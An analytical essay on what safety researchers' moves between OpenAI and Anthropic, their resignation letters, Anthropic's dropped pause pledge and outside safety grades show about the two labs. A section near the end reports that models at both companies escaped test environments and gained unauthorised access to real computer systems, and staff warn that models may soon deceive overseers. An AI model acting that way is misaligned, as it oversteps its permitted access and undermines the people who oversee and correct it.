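Safety researchers continued to move after 2024. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependency or signs of a mental health crisis.

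Vallone's move adds to the evidence because she had worked on harm to current users, while Leike had worked on controlling future systems. It shows that Anthropic could attract more than one kind of safety researcher. But her move was not independent of his, since she went to work for him, and her new job continued her old work less clearly than his did.

A month later OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. If Leike's move is evidence that Anthropic is safer, then Scandinaro's is evidence that OpenAI is, especially since he knew Anthropic from the inside.

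Scandinaro's move is probably weaker evidence than Leike's, because it came with a senior post responsible for a whole company's preparations for severe risks. OpenAI had advertised the post at about $550,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025). An ambitious safety researcher might accept such a post at either lab.

Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Schulman left after about six months. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

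### How the moves changed the labs

A researcher's move can make a lab safer even if it is poor evidence that the lab was safer before. Suppose the two companies were equally careful in April 2024 and Leike chose Anthropic only for its chips. His choice would be no evidence that Anthropic was safer. But Anthropic would have gained an experienced leader for its alignment research and OpenAI would have lost one, so Anthropic might have become safer as a result. His presence could also attract others, as it may have attracted Vallone.

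The effect on the world of many safety researchers joining Anthropic is less clear. Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise their employer, and some might be more useful at other companies, in government or at non-profits. He joined anyway because he thought his own work would go better there.

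People's choices are also hard to interpret because a researcher who considers OpenAI the more dangerous company has a reason to work there. One more careful person may make a bigger difference where there are fewer of them, so a researcher might choose OpenAI because they think Anthropic is safer.

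## Researchers who left Anthropic, and what both companies did next

Leike and Schulman chose Anthropic before either had worked there. Their judgment is easier to assess now, because several people have since left Anthropic and said why, and both companies have had to choose publicly between safety and speed.

### Schulman's five months

Schulman confirmed in February 2025 that he had left Anthropic the week before, after about five months. In a statement reprinted in Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, he wrote that he had enjoyed the research environment and his colleagues but had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He thanked Leike and Dario Amodei, among others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Engadget that the company was sad to see him go but fully supported his decision.

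John Schulman left Anthropic to join Mira Murati's start-up. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that the firm had not yet announced a name or a clear product direction. It had no safety record to judge, so he presumably chose it for other reasons, such as the people or the chance to help build a company. Similar reasons may have drawn him to Anthropic.

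There is little evidence that Schulman was disappointed with Anthropic's approach to safety, though some readers took his quick exit as a sign that he was. If, to use invented figures, 5 percent of researchers who are content with Anthropic's approach leave within six months, and 10 percent of those who are disappointed do, a quick exit would double the odds that he was disappointed. But if half of the disappointed leavers would hint at it in public, only 5 percent of disappointed researchers would both leave early and keep quiet, the same share as for contented ones. Schulman's statement was friendly and gave no such hint, so on these figures his exit and statement together leave the odds unchanged.

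His exit weakens the popular argument that his arrival was an endorsement of Anthropic, since leaving would count against the company by the same loose standard. Giving little weight to either move is more reasonable.

### Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies

Jacob Coxon is a more useful witness because he worked at both companies and explained his resignation at length. He is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics and spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so Coxon was not a safety researcher. He worked first at OpenAI and moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

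He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread that Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

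Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This supports part of the 2024 reading, that Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously. However, on Coxon's account they also treat the danger as a reason to stay ahead, so the company does not slow down because of it.

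Coxon was more specific in an interview with Axios, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He worried that it would do so later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He was criticizing Anthropic's strategy and did not accuse it of breaking its own rules. He had been there for only four months, in a job that may have given him little view of how the company decides to release a model, so it is only mildly reassuring that he saw no compromises.

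Coxon's finances make him more credible. He told Mills that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their equity vests, and he left two months short of that. The company was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to be harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI. But he criticised both companies and thought OpenAI's staff understood the danger less well, so his OpenAI shares do not explain what he said.

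Coxon had made the same move as Leike, and after four months he regretted working at either company. He did not go back to OpenAI or call it safer. What he said is consistent with Anthropic being slightly safer than OpenAI, but he thought any safety gap was too small to justify working at Anthropic.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In the rest of his reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He described the risk from current models as low.

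Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and had no reliable way to align them.

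Two team leaders thus endorsed much of a damaging resignation while their employer was preparing to list its shares. This suggests Anthropic's staff feel able to talk about the danger. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic differs from OpenAI, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in the same month. Warnings about extinction also fit Anthropic's public image. An employee who revealed that the company had skipped a safety test would take a greater risk and tell outsiders more about its conduct.

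Leike left OpenAI to continue the superalignment mission at Anthropic. More than two years later, Hubinger, a senior colleague in the same field, said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. His admission matters most to people who had inferred from Leike's move that Anthropic had the problem under control.

### Sharma's and Zarkesh's letters

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, had already resigned in February 2026. In a letter quoted in a hostile blog post, *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The blogger complained that people who write such letters never explain the safety concerns behind them. That is a fair objection to the passage about pressure, because readers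 can't tell which decisions Sharma meant. Still, he led safety work at Anthropic, and his complaint resembles Leike's about OpenAI.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in February. These resignations are therefore weak evidence of which company is safer.

Shaya Zarkesh wrote the fullest criticism by a former Anthropic employee. He joined in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Like Coxon, he was not a safety researcher. He left in late summer 2026, partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

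In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gave Anthropic a great deal of credit for hiring altruistic people, publishing valuable alignment research and setting important precedents for openness about safety. He also praised the sacrifices it had recently made without waiting for its rivals: bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving models to safety work.

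His doubts were about the company's effect on everyone else. He argued that Anthropic had pushed OpenAI and Google to hurry by building some of the most capable models, and that Chinese developers had learned from those models' outputs. He thought its hostility to competitors and to China had also made cooperation harder. Zarkesh connected this hostility to the race. Anthropic justifies building powerful models by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals. If they came to trust OpenAI more, they would find it harder to defend moving so fast.

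This argument applies to why people move to Anthropic as well as to what they do there. Colleagues are unlikely to challenge a researcher who joins because OpenAI seems reckless, since that belief is already common at Anthropic and supports its business strategy. Zarkesh wrote that he did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. He later had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and became more confident in his doubts. He may have overcorrected, since people who have just quit also have a reason to believe they were right to leave.

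Zarkesh's evidence about OpenAI was mostly its decision to publish figures on how well its base models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress that could help labs agree on a common pace. He called this "a true olive branch", though he acknowledged that OpenAI might want a pacing rule based on that measure because it would benefit from one. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but it weighs little against the complaints of people who worked there for years.

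Public criticism from former Anthropic staff is still rare. Nolan observed that the company had largely avoided such resignations before Coxon's and that OpenAI had received most of the criticism. Leike and, later, David Robinson said that OpenAI put speed or products ahead of safety, whereas Coxon and Zarkesh thought people at Anthropic cared about safety but that its strategy was dangerous anyway. If all four were right, Anthropic has the better safety culture, but that may not make a catastrophe much less likely.

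Leike was still at Anthropic in January 2026, about twenty months after he joined, when Vallone came to work for him. By then he knew the company from the inside, so his decision to stay was better informed than his decision to join. The rising value of his shares gave him another reason to stay. In February, Anthropic gave up one of the promises that had set it apart.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its responsible scaling policy a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make it safe (Fortune, 2026). Amodei admitted that month that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*.

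Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. That could be true, but the argument works only if Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, and its promise to pause was one of the clearest public signs that it was. Without the promise, outsiders have to rely more on the company's own judgement.

The loss is smaller if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. A company that admits it will not stop alone at least gives governments an accurate idea of what to expect. The pledge was in force when Leike and Schulman chose Anthropic in 2024, and it may have influenced them. Their choices cannot count as approval of a policy the company adopted two years later.

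Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company had handled some other matters badly. He also listed what Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business: supporting California's AI safety law, strictly limiting what its models will do in biology, and delaying the release of its Mythos model.

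A company's expensive choices are better evidence about it than its slogans, just as Coxon's lost equity is better evidence than a friendly farewell. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive. He also thought that other legitimate considerations, including some the public could not see, had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, a less safety-minded company in the same position might have done the same.

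Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the pledge. It delayed a training run, a decision Zarkesh praised. Amodei also announced several measures in early December to slow work on the next model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). These steps show that the company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it can reverse them whenever it likes, which was harder with a published commitment.

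### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026 both companies announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). OpenAI also stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

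Anthropic at first judged its models too leniently. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

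These incidents are a more direct test of safety than anyone's choice of employer, and both companies failed it. By 2026 Anthropic employed Leike, Vallone, Hubinger and many other safety researchers, and its models still carried out break-ins, as OpenAI's did. Counting the break-ins would not settle which company was worse, because a lab that runs more tests or checks its records more carefully will find more of them. The companies' responses are more informative, and they looked much alike.

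Staff at both companies remained worried in November. At least 24 sources told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, and some said executives were out of touch with the risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". This is sensible, and it limits how much credit either company deserves for delaying a release.

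### Grades and verdicts from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The difference is a little over a third of a letter grade. Google DeepMind was third with 2.01.

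The index ranks the companies in the order the 2024 moves suggested, and it covers far more of each company's conduct than one researcher could see. But graders outside a company have to rely heavily on what it discloses, so a lab that publishes a lot may score better than an equally careful one that publishes less. The graders also knew Anthropic's reputation, which the 2024 moves had helped to build, and they gave these grades before the companies disclosed the summer's break-ins.

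Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the same index showed the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic could therefore keep its lead while becoming less strict than it was when Leike arrived.

The graders compared companies with one another, but Zarkesh asked in his November letter whether Anthropic had made the world better, and he found its overall effect hard to justify. Amodei had answered similar criticism a month earlier in his reply to Calvin. He called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for its competitors by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He believed this worked much better if that company was among the leaders.

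Zarkesh and the graders can both be right. Mowshowitz had made a similar point in October, when he wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate, and that how much this advantage matters depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. He gave Anthropic a reasonable chance of succeeding if careful work and good intentions are mostly enough, but thought the outlook was grim whichever company was ahead if the problem is much harder than that.
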